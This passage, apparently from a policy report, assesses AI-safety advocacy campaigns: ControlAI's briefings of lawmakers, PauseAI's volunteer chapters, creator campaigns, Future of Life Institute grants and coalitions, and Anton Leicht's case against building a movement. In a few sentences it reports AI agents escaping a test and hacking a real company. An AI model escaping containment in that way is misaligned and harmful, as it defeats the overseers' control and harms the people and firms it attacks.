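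The public list is meant to persuade more parliamentarians as well as to record support. ControlAI's staff recall in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first supporters were the hardest to win, because early signatories saw more risk in taking a stance and had no colleagues to point to. After about ten had signed, support grew steadily with the number of briefings, and after 40 or 50 signatures it grew faster than that.

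lgonza reports that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between Commons and Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had 9 to 15 full-time employees over the period, about three of whom worked on briefing British parliamentarians. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti describes the budget only as small compared to the scale of the problem.

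ControlAI says that 48.5 percent of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign, not counting those who signed without a meeting or before their meeting began. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings, briefings would account for about 80 of the 125 signatories. The rest must have signed by some easier route, such as replying to an email. Their signatures help the campaign but are weaker evidence that briefings persuade lawmakers.

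To judge whether 125 is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Three of those are close enough to be informative:

| Campaign | Demand | Total staff | Parliamentarians who signed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 9–15 | 125 | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | About 15, mostly volunteers | 246 | About 5.5 years |
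| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 4–6 | 87 | About 12 months |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Binding climate law | About 120–150 | 412 | 3.5 years |

ControlAI recruited about 94 supporters a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour and 87 for the People's Pledge. The Big Ask averaged 118, but it had roughly ten times ControlAI's staff and asked less of its supporters, who only had to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that involves little commitment. ControlAI also started without contacts in Parliament, while the People's Pledge had majority public support and got Boris Johnson's signature within ten days.

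Members of Torchbearer Community wrote the comparison. The group collaborates with ControlAI, and some ControlAI employees helped found it. The writers disclose this conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They themselves rated how much each campaign asked of parliamentarians, and gave ControlAI's request their highest grade.

That grade seems generous for the statement itself. It notes that scientists and chief executives have warned of extinction, holds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation, which the government had already promised. It doesn't use the word "ban". *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 in support of a prohibition, fewer than the 93 at Westminster who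 had signed the statement by May. The letter went out within about a week of the bill's introduction, so more may have agreed later. Still, 70 is the better measure of support for what ControlAI wants.

A dedicated organization can choose its demand without consulting anyone, but it still needs politicians to promote it, and even a committed supporter may have other priorities. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign for ControlAI, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, what she would count as success. She began with serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, then added recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails.

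ControlAI is now trying the method in other countries. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to Andrea Miotti. One employee in Canada and another in Germany had together reached more than 100 lawmakers. If those numbers are accurate, the method doesn't depend on anything specific to Westminster.

### PauseAI

PauseAI started in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, recruited volunteers online, and some of them started groups in their own countries. An undated page for potential partners described PauseAI as "100% Volunteer-Run". Since December 2025 the global organization has had a small paid executive team, a board and a chief executive, Maxime Fournes.

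The fullest account of PauseAI's record is a funding appeal from about June 2026 by da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They put the group's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000. The Future of Life Institute spent as much every five days in 2025. PauseAI's figure is self-reported but plausible, because the group ran mostly on volunteers and had at first hired only two contractors.

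PauseAI's claim of a presence in more than 15 countries is a count of national groups, which differ widely. The French group has more than a hundred paying members and its own employees, and it had started ten local groups since December. In Romania and Spain, by contrast, volunteers had launched only their first or second initiatives when the organization entered its professional phase. Twelve groups took part in the first joint campaign, which sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. PauseAI had no organized presence in Asia, and its count excludes the United States, where the separate PauseAI US operates. The count fairly describes how far the volunteers have spread, but in several countries the group is a few people who have begun to meet.

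PauseAI tries to grow by having each organizer train others. In Germany, for instance, a full-time volunteer travels to a new city, helps local people run their first event and brings them into a monthly call. National groups decide most things for themselves but must accept a shared charter, mission and code of conduct, and the central organization can withdraw their right to use the name. The organizers want the movement to grow fast without becoming hostile to AI in general.

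They may find that hard to prevent. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the appeal, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Another commenter pointed out that the public will judge PauseAI and PauseAI US by each other's conduct as long as they share a name, whatever their legal structure.

PauseAI's biggest protest was the London march of February 2026, which it organized with groups that focus on AI's present-day harms. By PauseAI's account, it was the largest AI safety protest up to that time. The American walkout that October also relied on partner organizations, so the larger turnouts to date have come through alliances.

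PauseAI's immediate constraint is money. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that its funds would last until October 2026. They estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive, which is more than it had spent in an average year, and asked for about $1 million to grow as planned. Around 200 people apply to volunteer every month, more than the organization can take in.

### Team Human and the online creators

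The Center for AI Safety has tried reaching the public through online video creators, which requires neither NGOs nor a membership of its own. Team Human, a campaign the centre supports, launched on 3 October 2026 with a group of creators who have more than 300 million subscribers between them. The centre said that creators such as Lindsay Nikole and Kyle Hill had published videos about AI and asked their audiences to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

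Anyone who signs on Team Human's *#TeamHuman* page gives a country and postcode so that the centre can direct the signature to the right representative. The centre planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. The page also proposes that governments track the specialized chips developers need, much as they track nuclear material, and that the big powers slow down together under an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

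Creators offer some of what an established NGO does. They have large audiences that trust them for reasons unrelated to AI, and they can lend that trust to a new cause. They also need no approval from a board or an annual conference, and can film an appeal the same week. But a creator has no lawyers, no contacts among diplomats and no obligation to mention the subject again. Most of the participants' commitment is probably closer to a signature than to a standing programme.

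The 300 million figure is a poor measure of support. One person may subscribe to several of the channels, and many subscribers will never watch the relevant video. The engineer Mark Rober alone accounts for 83.1 million, more than a quarter of the total. Some of the channels also have many viewers too young to vote. Lawmakers will care instead about how many of their own constituents signed, and the centre's announcement five days after the launch did not include a count.

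The participants' reasons differ, too. Nikole says she signed because she wants to protect the environment and worries about critical thinking and creativity, while Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. Joseph's Machines cites the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of a test and hacked a real company. Even when a campaign avoids NGOs, the people who deliver its message bring their own concerns, although here they all agreed to the same sentence.

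### From briefings to laws

All these groups can show outputs, meaning things they did or got others to sign or attend, but donors ultimately want outcomes, such as laws, votes and company decisions. Most of the published figures are for outputs. Many of these, including the number of briefings, the conversion rate, the emails and the size of the chapters, come only from the groups themselves. Outsiders can check others, because ControlAI names its supporters on its website and Parliament records debates and bills.

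ControlAI's most solid achievement is drafting the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralize or get around the human authorities in charge. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, restrict the steps that lead to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. A specialist group can do this kind of drafting, which a general charity usually can't.

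But it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* put its second reading on 13 November 2026 and expected it to go little further without government backing. The government had answered the parliamentarians' letter by calling a ban the wrong approach. In March, eleven MPs had backed an amendment, written with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch".

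Official language did change. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and that controlling it would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office and may have contributed. But Burnham cited the views of the government's AI Security Institute, and months of incidents involving escaped AI agents would have worried him even if he had never heard of ControlAI.

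The groups' own claims of influence raise the same problem. Miotti says that ControlAI's work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. He and a colleague testified at those hearings, so ControlAI probably played some role. Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, offers a little outside confirmation in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, where he repeats the demand under his own name and mentions ControlAI twice.

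PauseAI may have influenced Google DeepMind. Its British group organized an open letter to the company's head, which 60 policymakers signed. An article about the letter disclosed that the company had not given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Public embarrassment could well have helped, but only people inside the company know whether it did.

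In the United States, two bills to ban superintelligence have been in committee since September 2026, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. They would also pause training above a certain amount of computing power until a new federal department was ready. The draft bill that ControlAI had shared with congressional offices would leave other AI development alone, so the introduction of these broader bills is at best a partial success for the group. A strong bill would need two-thirds of both chambers to overcome the president's veto, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that would be pretty hard to get even after the Democrats' large gains in November.

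Campaigners also face much better-funded opposition. By lgonza's count, British ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has not won a law after two years, but that doesn't prove its method wrong. The Big Ask, which had far more supporters, took three and a half years to win the Climate Change Act.

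### The missing constituency

The existing dedicated groups speak for few people. The Future of Life Institute has one main donor, ControlAI has a small staff, and PauseAI's most successful national group has a hundred or so paying members. Unlike a union leader, they cannot tell a minister that they represent a large number of dues-paying voters.

da Rui and Fournes accept this and treat it as the main reason to fund PauseAI. They imagine an expert from ControlAI who briefs a member of the European Parliament. She finds the case convincing and does nothing, because acting would mean a quarrel with an industry that her government is courting, and none of her voters has ever raised the subject. A better briefing wouldn't help. Six months of letters from constituents would, because she could then defend her position to colleagues. Something close to this happened at PauseAI's conference in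 Brussels in February 2026, where the Green member Saskia Bricmont agreed with the organizers but asked for more public support.

Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else but go out of business if they lose it alone. A visible movement shows a politician that he would not be alone in taking a position. PauseAI thinks voters' letters to politicians don't have to be eloquent, because experts make the argument and the letters only have to show that voters care enough to write.

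ControlAI's experience partly contradicts this. British subscribers to its mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians by May 2026, but these accounted for only about five to ten of the 125 signatories. As far as anyone knows, most of the rest signed without hearing from a worried voter. PauseAI could reply that signing is easy for a politician, and that voters' pressure will matter once a government has to confront the companies. That seems partly right, and it fits the resistance to Sobel's bill. Still, da Rui and Fournes concede that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, though they argue that the incentives to continue are much stronger for AI.

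Unions and churches already have such a constituency, so founding a new organization may not be the quickest way to build one. Supporters of a new organization could reply that union and church members joined for other reasons and may not put this danger first when they vote. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years. By January 2026, some 30,000 people in Britain and the United States together had contacted a lawmaker through ControlAI's tools, far fewer than the roughly 200,000 who wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask.

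## Dedicated groups that fund and convene established ones

Some advocates propose combining the expertise of a dedicated organization with the constituency of a union or church. The dedicated organization would supply money, technical knowledge and a place to meet, while established groups would speak to their own members and to the politicians who need those members' votes. An AI institute could then work with a teachers' union instead of recruiting teachers itself, and the union would not need to hire an AI researcher.

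A convener might also make up for the lack of a single gatekeeper, because an outsider that doesn't compete with any of the separate networks can invite them all to the same meeting.

The Future of Life Institute has tried this mixed approach on the largest scale, through grants and meetings. When it invited grant applications in early 2025, it called the debate on advanced AI "something of a closed shop", limited to a few executives, policymakers and think tanks. It argued that many lawmakers understand the risks but feel little pressure to act because they doubt that their voters are worried.

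### Grants for unions, parents and faith groups

The Future of Life Institute planned to award up to $5 million in all, according to its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*. It expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $500,000, for projects of up to three years. But it committed only the first year's money and made later payments depend on satisfactory progress.

Applicants had to explain why they chose a particular group and how they would reach it. The institute strongly preferred projects with professional organizers and with people who already knew the group well. It warned it was unlikely to give existing organizations general support or to fund projects that dismissed the risks of uncontrollable AI systems. The successful applicants had therefore probably accepted some of the institute's views before it funded them.

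On these terms a union could hire an organizer or two for a limited time but could hardly build a permanent programme. The whole scheme was also smaller than the institute's 2026 "Protect What's Human" advertising campaign, which had a budget of up to $8 million.

The institute lists 14 projects. If it spent the full $5 million on them, the average grant was about $357,000. Several were for work with the kinds of established groups that advocates most want to reach:

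- **Trade unions in Germany and Greece.** One grant was for mobilizing the German unions Ver.di and IG Metall and the Greek confederations GSEE and ADEDY "to defend workers and society against AI misuse". Another supported work with unions through Talk to the City, a software platform for collecting and summarizing people's opinions.
- **Parents.** A project called "Building Parent Power for AI Safety" was to study parents' concerns about their children's use of AI, produce safety resources, and press legislators and companies to act.
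- **Faith groups.** The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and AI and Faith, a network concerned with the ethics of AI, were to write educational materials for religious communities. A separate grant paid for a survey of Buddhist groups that might take an interest in AI safety.

The institute says the programme is complete but reports no results for these projects. Its summaries don't show how many members the organizers reached or whether any of the four German and Greek bodies changed its position on frontier AI.

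The institute also did not describe any of the work with unions, parents or faith groups as a campaign for a limit on frontier AI. That demand appears in projects with no such partner. One was meant to prevent progress towards superintelligence and make an international moratorium on scaling up AI seem normal. Another was to spread the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." The institute had asked applicants to start from each group's own concerns. That is sensible advice for an organizer, but a metalworkers' union that starts from surveillance at work may not move on to limits on frontier AI.

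### The grant to The Elders

The Elders, a group Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, have no mass membership, but heads of government are likely to take their calls. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists support for the group's Long-View Leadership project but gives no amount. The project urges leaders to solve hard problems instead of merely managing them, rely on scientific evidence, and consider long-term risks even when powerful interests object, on AI and other issues.

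The Elders had already called for global co-operation on AI in 2023, so the grant didn't create their interest. Some of them later made more specific demands. Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland, and Juan Manuel Santos, former president of Colombia, signed the call for international red lines in September 2025. A month later, Robinson was also among the first to sign the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. Both signed as individuals, and they might have done so without the grant.

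In its 2024 awards, the institute also treated its two kinds of partner differently. It gave Encode, the dedicated youth organization, general support that Encode could spend as it saw fit. It gave the Federation of American Scientists, an established group that scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, support for an 18-month project on AI and global risk.

### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration was made

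The institute had more visible success as a host. Its guests produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration over several workshops and a final meeting at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, held on 26–28 January 2026 according to the conference website. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), a report for The Verge, says that about 90 people came and that none knew who else would be there until they walked in. Max Tegmark had invited them. Joe Allen, a former reporter for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, had also attended an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan.

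The organizers kept the AI industry out. In 2017 the institute had drawn up 23 principles for AI research with more than 100 technology figures at Asilomar in California, and the endorsers included Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, told Nguyen that she had since watched corporate interests come to dominate one meeting after another because of their size and money. The ban evidently didn't cover every AI business, since the conference website lists the head of Conjecture, a small AI safety company, as a participant.

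The list of those present was officially private, but the website carries biographies of dozens of people. They include staff of the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, Common Cause, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, as well as a mother whose son died after a social media challenge. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, is also listed. Three of the institute's own staff on the list work full time or part of the time on relations with labour and religious groups, a less conspicuous kind of support than a grant.

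The G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious groups together around G20 meetings, published its own account. According to Richardson in *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, opened by contrasting AI as a tool with a "race to replace" people. Richardson says he also asked for a declaration by the end of the meeting. The guests then discussed wealth and power, human dignity, and freedom and privacy.

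They agreed faster than Allen had expected, and 94 percent of them approved even the least popular principle. The institute had chosen the guests and written the preamble, which makes the agreement less surprising, but some of the groups helped to write the text. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't come to New Orleans but took part in the drafting. She had talked with Tegmark for months and found that her union's rules for AI in schools resembled the institute's ideas. "We've been on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it", she told Nguyen.

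The text has 34 principles, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, a report from the news agency AFP. The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, gives 33. A version on the conference website probably explains the difference, because one principle, on honesty about what AI systems can do, appears in it twice. The principles come under five headings:

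- **Keeping humans in charge.** The text repeats the October 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence, and adds that powerful systems need an off-switch.
- **Avoiding concentration of power.** Governments should prevent AI monopolies and refuse to bail out AI companies.
- **Protecting the human experience.** Companies must test chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, and must label AI content that people could mistake for human work.
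- **Human agency and liberty.** AI systems must not have legal personhood, and people should have power over their personal data.
- **Responsibility and accountability for AI companies.** Executives should face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm or if they are responsible for prohibited products aimed at children.

Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of these principles, so a union could sign without a vote on each of them. By September 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* had 42 organizational signatories. The labour signatories were the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The institute first told The Verge that the AFL-CIO itself, the main American union federation, had signed, but later corrected this.

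Faith bodies on the list include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The president of the National Association of Evangelicals endorsed the text as an individual. Public Citizen and the Center for Study of Responsive Law signed as consumer groups, and Parents RISE! and the Heat Initiative signed as groups concerned with children. The civil liberties union, the Heritage Foundation and the Latter-day Saints are not on the list, although their staff appear on the conference website.

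Most of the leaders who signed had not asked their members. The institute partly addressed this with a poll of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, in which every principle tested won at least 69 percent support, according to Nguyen. But respondents chose between opposing statements, and few people would choose the opposite of keeping humans in control. The poll gives little indication of how many union members would want their dues spent on the subject.

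### The coalition and the assembly

Some of the people from New Orleans then set up a permanent body. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organizations on four continents. Its co-founders are:

- Tomicah Tillemann, its chief executive
- Lara Galinsky, its executive director, who was listed for New Orleans as head of partnerships at Project Liberty
- Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, an organization that wants people to control their own data online
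- Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute
- Max Henderson of Ergo Impact

Its members work in five areas. They co-ordinate state, federal and international policy, design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", help countries other than the United States and China to work together, develop and test campaign messages, and try to create demand for better AI products. None of this includes demanding a moratorium, and the second area involves building AI.

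The coalition also looks less like a popular movement than the Declaration did. Its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, Ergo Impact, the philanthropic Omidyar Network and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. No union, church or parents' group is on it. The coalition's members include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital and an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, which can brief officials well but would struggle to bring large numbers of people to a protest.

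The Future of Life Institute also held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly for leaders and advocates in Washington in 2026. A meeting like that can keep members of a coalition in touch, but it requires very little of those who attend.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Specialist AI institutes had used a similar method to address diplomats a few months earlier. On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organizations supported it. They asked governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, and to have them operating and enforced by the end of 2026.

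The organizers left the choice of limits to scientists and diplomats and offered only examples, such as governments keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons or forbidding the release of systems that can improve themselves without human permission. An organization could therefore sign because of the danger that mattered most to it. Media Rights Agenda, the Nigerian press freedom group, signed a text that lists widespread disinformation alongside engineered pandemics.

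Signing the call for red lines commits a supporter to much less than signing the Declaration. A group that endorses the Declaration takes a position on monopolies, privacy, children and corporate liability, any of which might upset its own members. Supporters of the call have to accept only one request to governments. That request also had a deadline, which makes it easier to tell if it has failed.

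The call had asked for limits to be in operation by the end of 2026, but even a sympathetic campaigner expected slower progress. Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, which helps civil society groups use AI, hoped that governments might begin negotiating a binding treaty by then. He was speaking to CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of such groups, in the interview *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*.

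### What the signatories did next

Some of the signatories have left a record of what they did afterwards, and they fall roughly into the four degrees of involvement.

Most groups did little more than sign. The G20 Interfaith Forum went slightly further by telling its readers about New Orleans and asking them to sign too. A year later, Media Rights Agenda signed the stronger call for a moratorium on frontier AI, a real change in what it demanded, although signing still required very little of the group.

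The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of policy experts and human rights advocates, later joined the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Project Liberty helped found. Both groups had worked on technology policy for years, so neither is a good example of an outside group taking up a new subject.

Ekō, a campaigning organization with 23 million members worldwide, used its own staff time to run a public petition, also titled *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. It told its members that the people behind the declaration had asked it to help create "the largest public campaign on AI in history". The petition was still running in July 2026 or later, at least four months after the launch. Ekō rewrote the case for its own supporters, putting billionaires, energy bills and healthcare costs near the start. It also benefits from the petition, because people who sign may receive its other appeals.

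The American Federation of Teachers already had a position on AI in schools and has continued to speak about AI in its own name. In April 2026 Weingarten called on Congress and the administration to make sure a human being is in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Her words are close to the Declaration's first heading. But Axios noted that speakers at the event still treated AI as more or less inevitable, and the head of the car workers' union talked about a 32-hour week. A shorter week would share the gains from AI but would not stop anyone from training a larger model.

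The clearest case of adoption is the November 2026 lawsuit. Three of its four plaintiffs, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, had signed the Declaration. Suing the companies takes lawyers, money and a willingness to make enemies. The plaintiffs also want a halt to new models, which is a stronger demand than any in the Declaration.

It is unclear how much the Declaration contributed. Public Citizen already had a standing AI programme in 2025, and the Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on the subject. The meetings may have helped the plaintiffs find one another, or merely attracted groups that were about to act anyway. Of the 42 signatories, only a few have visibly spent much of their own money or time on limiting frontier AI.

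### Whether recruited partners are independent

Opponents can say that partners paid or recruited by a specialist body are not independent. If the Future of Life Institute pays for a project, chooses the guests and writes the preamble, a senator may reasonably wonder whether he is hearing from teachers or from the institute. Opponents already make this accusation against groups that dedicated organizations helped to assemble. When Humans First, a new campaign group, held a meeting in a New York church in March 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks called it "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

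Humans First also shows how quickly allies can change direction. It presented itself as nonpartisan, and its organizers included Allen and a former activist in the left-wing Sunrise Movement, Jeremy Ornstein, who was listed in New Orleans as working on movement strategy for the Center for AI Safety. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that exactly a month after the church meeting, the group became an organization of "grassroots conservatives" with an "America First" policy on AI.

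Humans First shows the risk of building new cross-party groups more than the risk of working with established ones, because it had no long-standing membership to resist the change. A few organizers couldn't turn the American Federation of Teachers into a conservative group in a month, because it has elected leaders, rules and many members who would object.

Grant funding creates a different risk, because the work may stop when the grant ends. The institute makes this more likely by favoring project grants over general support and by releasing money a year at a time, although yearly releases also let it stop funding work that goes badly.

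Defenders of the mixed course reply that coalitions commonly begin this way, because somebody has to write the first draft, book the hotel and recruit the second organization. Many groups joined the campaign against autonomous weapons only after Human Rights Watch had called for a ban, and few people would say those groups lacked opinions of their own. Weingarten gives a practical reason for joining. Her union could have pushed for child safety on its own, but she thinks lawmakers become nervous when other unions, religious organizations and some political opponents ask for the same thing.

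Some evidence also suggests that grants don't guarantee agreement. Encode, the Federation of American Scientists, the Institute for Security and Technology and AI and Faith all appear in the institute's grant summaries, and the conference website lists someone from each, but none of the four was among the organizational signatories by September 2026. They may have had legal or procedural reasons, but the institute's money evidently didn't oblige them to sign.

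Partners may not depend on one convener for long, either. The Institute for Family Studies' *Faith leaders* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, another dedicated group, organized faith leaders who argued that a human check on AI decisions was a good start but not enough. Allen thinks statements of principle are useful but doubts that organizers can do much more than start a movement. He told the meeting in New Orleans that nobody was going to "engineer a pro-human movement" and that people could only inspire one.

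The institute planned to choose its grantees in June 2025, so the first year's money would have run out around the middle of 2026. The longest projects would end in about 2028. If a union still paid someone to work on frontier AI after its grant ended, that would be the best evidence that the partnership had lasted beyond the grant.

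## The objection to popular advocacy of either kind

Unions, PauseAI's volunteers and grant-funded coalitions all try to turn public worry about AI into pressure on governments. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, believes people who care about AI safety should stop organizing this pressure. He takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but thinks a popular movement would make good policy on them less likely.

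### Leicht's argument

Leicht begins *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published on his blog *Threading the Needle* in September 2025, by arguing that few people will march over technical arguments about losing control of AI. Organizers will therefore have to appeal to people who fear for their jobs, dislike technology companies or worry about the environment. They will need a big, simple demand to hold those people together. Whistleblower protection may be useful, but it won't draw large crowds to a protest.

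Leicht expects any such demand to go out of date. Researchers don't yet know which policies would make AI safe, and the answer changes with factors such as the strength of Chinese models and how much computing power developers spend on running models rather than training them. He says a movement built on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on a training limit of about 10^25 arithmetic operations, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Specialists can drop a proposal that stops making sense, but members of a movement often see a new demand as a betrayal. Britain's Leave campaign united people who disliked the European Union for different reasons, and Leicht doubts that anyone could have moved them to another cause.

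Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because they can point to the number of deaths. AI campaigners have no such figure for the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories, such as companies keeping their best models for internal use, might make things worse because outsiders can't watch those models.

Leicht argues that the movement's allies could easily redirect it if it had no lasting demand. Hostility to big corporations is more popular than fear of superintelligence, and many members would have joined because of that hostility.

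He also worries that funded campaigns could discredit support that already exists. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, after opposition from Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, among others. Leicht thinks the opposition impressed senators because it looked spontaneous. If a funded campaign had come first, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the opposition as artificial. Organizers have told him that votes count regardless of who inspired them. He replies that politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what millions of people think, and that activists recruited by a funder are a poor sign of that.

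Leicht thinks policy experts would suffer too, because most people know little about AI safety and would judge the whole field by its protests. Radical groups sometimes help moderate ones, but he thinks this requires the public to see them as separate, which is difficult when the same donors fund both.

Later events give this part of the argument some support. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack, but reporters had already connected the group with the suspect. In a milder case, the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to direct its public engagement but parted ways with him after about two weeks, when clips surfaced of him saying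 that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the language.

It is unclear whether officials trusted policy experts less afterwards. People were at least still willing to raise the subject, since employees of leading AI companies made their public appeal about a slowdown three months after the attack.

### What he would do instead

Leicht argues that donors should avoid movement-building and support narrow groups, each with one constituency and one issue. His model is Encode, which combined its standing as a youth organization with work on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Unions could do something similar on jobs, and artists on copyright. Because such groups don't present themselves as AI safety groups, their mistakes would do less harm to the experts.

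Many of these groups would be established organizations, so Leicht has little objection to a union that campaigns on AI at work, but he does object when someone recruits the union to demand a moratorium.

He went further in *Seductive Salience* (2026), where he argues that politicians will use any prominent AI issue to make points they already wanted to make. If unemployment rises for some unrelated reason, voters may still blame AI. He therefore wants policies that need precision, including frontier safety rules and international treaties, to stay out of the news while experts and companies negotiate. Both sides could co-ordinate their political spending so that candidates talk about something else. Job losses will make headlines regardless, so he would draft sensible policies on them early and have them ready when politicians want them.

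The obvious objection is that this excludes the public from a decision about its own future. Leicht says it keeps him up at night, but he answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. That is a reasonable account of representative government, but it assumes that voters can still reverse a bad result, which someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has no reason to believe.

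### The record of the inside game

Besides insider jobs and lobbying, the strategy that Leicht and others prefer includes technical advice and narrow legislation. Transformer credits it with several results:

- President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set up transparency rules
- Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading laboratories to test models and inspired similar bodies abroad
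- requirements in the European Union's AI Act for transparency and for testers to attack models in search of flaws
- more computing power for safety research inside the companies

Much of this proved fragile. Donald Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Critics also suspect that companies employ safety researchers for show while building more powerful models as fast as before.

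Narrow bills can fail as well. California's SB 1047 (2024) covered only very large or expensive models and would have required safety plans, yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some advocates of coalition building conclude that moderation doesn't win the industry's consent. They want specialists to visit unions, churches and town halls, where people who worry about the power of a few rich companies might support many of the same laws. They also think that, as long as nobody turns violent, the danger of a backlash is smaller than Leicht claims.

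Leicht addresses his answer to the companies. He warns that if they refuse every compromise, they will drive advocates to stir up populist anger, and they will end up with much worse rules.

### Knowledge or pressure

PauseAI disagrees with Leicht about why governments have done so little, and blames the lack of public support that Saskia Bricmont mentioned in Brussels. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

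They accept part of Leicht's premise. They call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared, but they also say a movement needs a single clear demand. Leicht would reply that by the time a better instrument appears, the members will be attached to the pause.

The head of the French think tank CeSIA takes a third view in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He thinks experts already know enough to recommend useful measures and that officials' beliefs are the obstacle. He estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence. He recommends talking to officials repeatedly, an insider strategy like Leicht's but much blunter. He runs an organization that does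 this work and tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

The employees' appeal of July 2026 gives some support to the view that knowledge is lacking. The signatories said the world lacked the tools to slow frontier development deliberately, so a government that wanted a slowdown tomorrow might not know how to verify one. But the signatories needed a government to help develop the tools, so political will was missing as well. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

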